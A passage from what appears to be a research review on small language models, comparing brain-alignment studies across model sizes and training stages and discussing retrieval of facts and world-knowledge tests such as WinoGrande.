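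#### Comparisons with the brain

Other researchers scan the brains of people reading or listening to a text and run a model on the same text. They then fit a regression that predicts the brain recordings from the model's internal activity, and test it on new text. The better the predictions, the higher the model's brain alignment.

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) measured brain alignment in eight Pythia models, from 14M to 6.9B parameters, at 34 points in training. Brain alignment rose sharply after about 128 million training tokens, peaked within roughly the first 8 billion and then levelled off or declined. Formal competence levelled off at around 4 billion tokens. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning kept rising through most of the 300 billion tokens, and followed brain alignment less closely than formal competence did.

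*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026) used a more specific signal, the difference between how well a model predicts activity in the left and right halves of the brain. In most people, the left half does more language processing. As OLMo 2 7B trained, it became better at predicting activity in the left half than in the right. This difference emerged at around 10 billion tokens, just as the model's scores on BLiMP and a similar test rose and it began to write well-formed text. Ten billion tokens is about 0.25% of the 4 trillion in its main training phase.

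The left-right difference did not follow the model's progress in arithmetic, science questions or common sense, most of which came later, or its ability to match brackets, which came earlier. In French and Chinese, both grammar and the left-right difference developed later than in English, as one would expect from a model trained mostly on English. This makes it less likely that the timing is a coincidence, but the link is still only a correlation. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier also caution against attributing brain alignment to syntax alone. They cite a 2024 experiment by Kauf and colleagues in which changing the meaning of sentences reduced alignment more than changing their word order.

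The evidence on model size is less consistent. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of internal units from every model, because a larger model otherwise gives the regression more inputs. With this control, alignment declined from 1B to 6.9B parameters. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, used each model's full internal representation. The 3B version of Qwen2.5 did as well as the 14B version, and both clearly beat the 1.5B version. The number of inputs cannot fully explain this pattern, because the 14B model would then have beaten the 3B model too.

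In *When smaller language models align better with the brain*, Yu and Li (2025) found that an ALBERT model with 12M parameters predicted activity in the brain's language areas slightly better than one with 235M (correlations of 0.092 and 0.087). ALBERT reuses the same parameters in every layer, so its parameter count understates how much processing it does.

None of these studies found that alignment keeps rising with size, but alignment is not a measure of grammar. Oota and colleagues found that models of about 1B parameters kept their scores on linguistic tests while predicting brain activity less well. Some compression methods lowered grammar scores but left alignment largely unchanged. But *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models deliberately made less brain-like did worse on linguistic tasks. Alignment and grammar are therefore connected, but too loosely for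 us to infer the size at which one levels off from the size at which the other does.

### Could a small model look up its facts?

The storage estimates support Collado-Montañez and colleagues' plan to combine a compact model with outside sources of facts. A fact in a database uses none of the model's parameters, and someone can correct it without retraining the model.

To look up facts, a model needs more than grammar. It has to identify when it needs a fact, write a search query that will find it, and interpret the text that comes back. If that text contradicts something the model learned imperfectly in training, it also has to select which version to use. In the released models, performance on sentence meaning improved greatly with size, unlike performance on grammar, so interpreting the results could be harder for a small model than writing a fluent answer.

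Some experiments from 2025 test the reading step by giving the model the text it needs. The adapted 360M Faroese model, for example, beat an 8B model on grammar but did much worse at choosing the correct answer from a passage. A search tool would not have helped, because the passage already contained the facts.

On the tests that gave the 23 released models a text or situation, medium-sized models clearly beat small ones, but large models did not clearly beat medium-sized ones. This suggests that a model of a few billion parameters might read well enough, though the problems with question formats make the comparison rough.

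These experiments leave out the search step. A fuller test would give models of several sizes the same search tool and separately record whether each model found the right document, answered correctly from it, and identified irrelevant documents. Without those separate results, we can't tell whether a small model's wrong answer came from a poor query or from poor reading, and only better reading would require more language ability.

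Keeping facts out of a small model's parameters is also a problem, because ordinary text is full of facts and a model learns them to predict the next word. For a model meant only to handle language, they are like the junk in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, which reduced the useful knowledge the model stored twentyfold. Putting a marker before every useful passage cut that loss to twofold. Markers work for whole documents, but grammar and facts occur in the same sentences. Training on language exercises improved grammar but somewhat reduced knowledge, which shows that developers can shift the balance between the two, but not that they can remove one and keep the other.

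#### Sentences that need world knowledge

Some sentences can't be understood through grammar alone. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier give a well-known example, in which a trophy does not fit into a suitcase "because it is too large". Here "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. Both readings are grammatical, and a reader chooses between them by knowing that a container has to be bigger than its contents.

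Looking up facts about trophies and suitcases would not help much, because people rarely write down knowledge this basic, and choosing what to look up would already require understanding the problem. The same is true of many everyday inferences, such as concluding that someone who gives away a bottle of water no longer has it.

WinoGrande is a collection of sentences like the one about the trophy, each with two possible answers. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested SmolLM2-360M on it as training went from 250 billion to 4 trillion tokens. BLiMP accuracy stayed at 80 or 81 percent throughout, while WinoGrande accuracy rose only from 55 to 61 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. So a model can reach the grammar plateau and still often fail to work out what "it" refers to.

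It might be more practical to separate common knowledge from rare knowledge. Rare facts, such as the birth date of a minor politician, together take up many parameters and are easy to find with a search engine. Common knowledge about things like containers and gifts is useful in many sentences, so it is worth storing in the model. A small model would then keep common knowledge and look up the rest. It would probably need more than 360M parameters, or a better way of learning common sense than SmolLM2 had.
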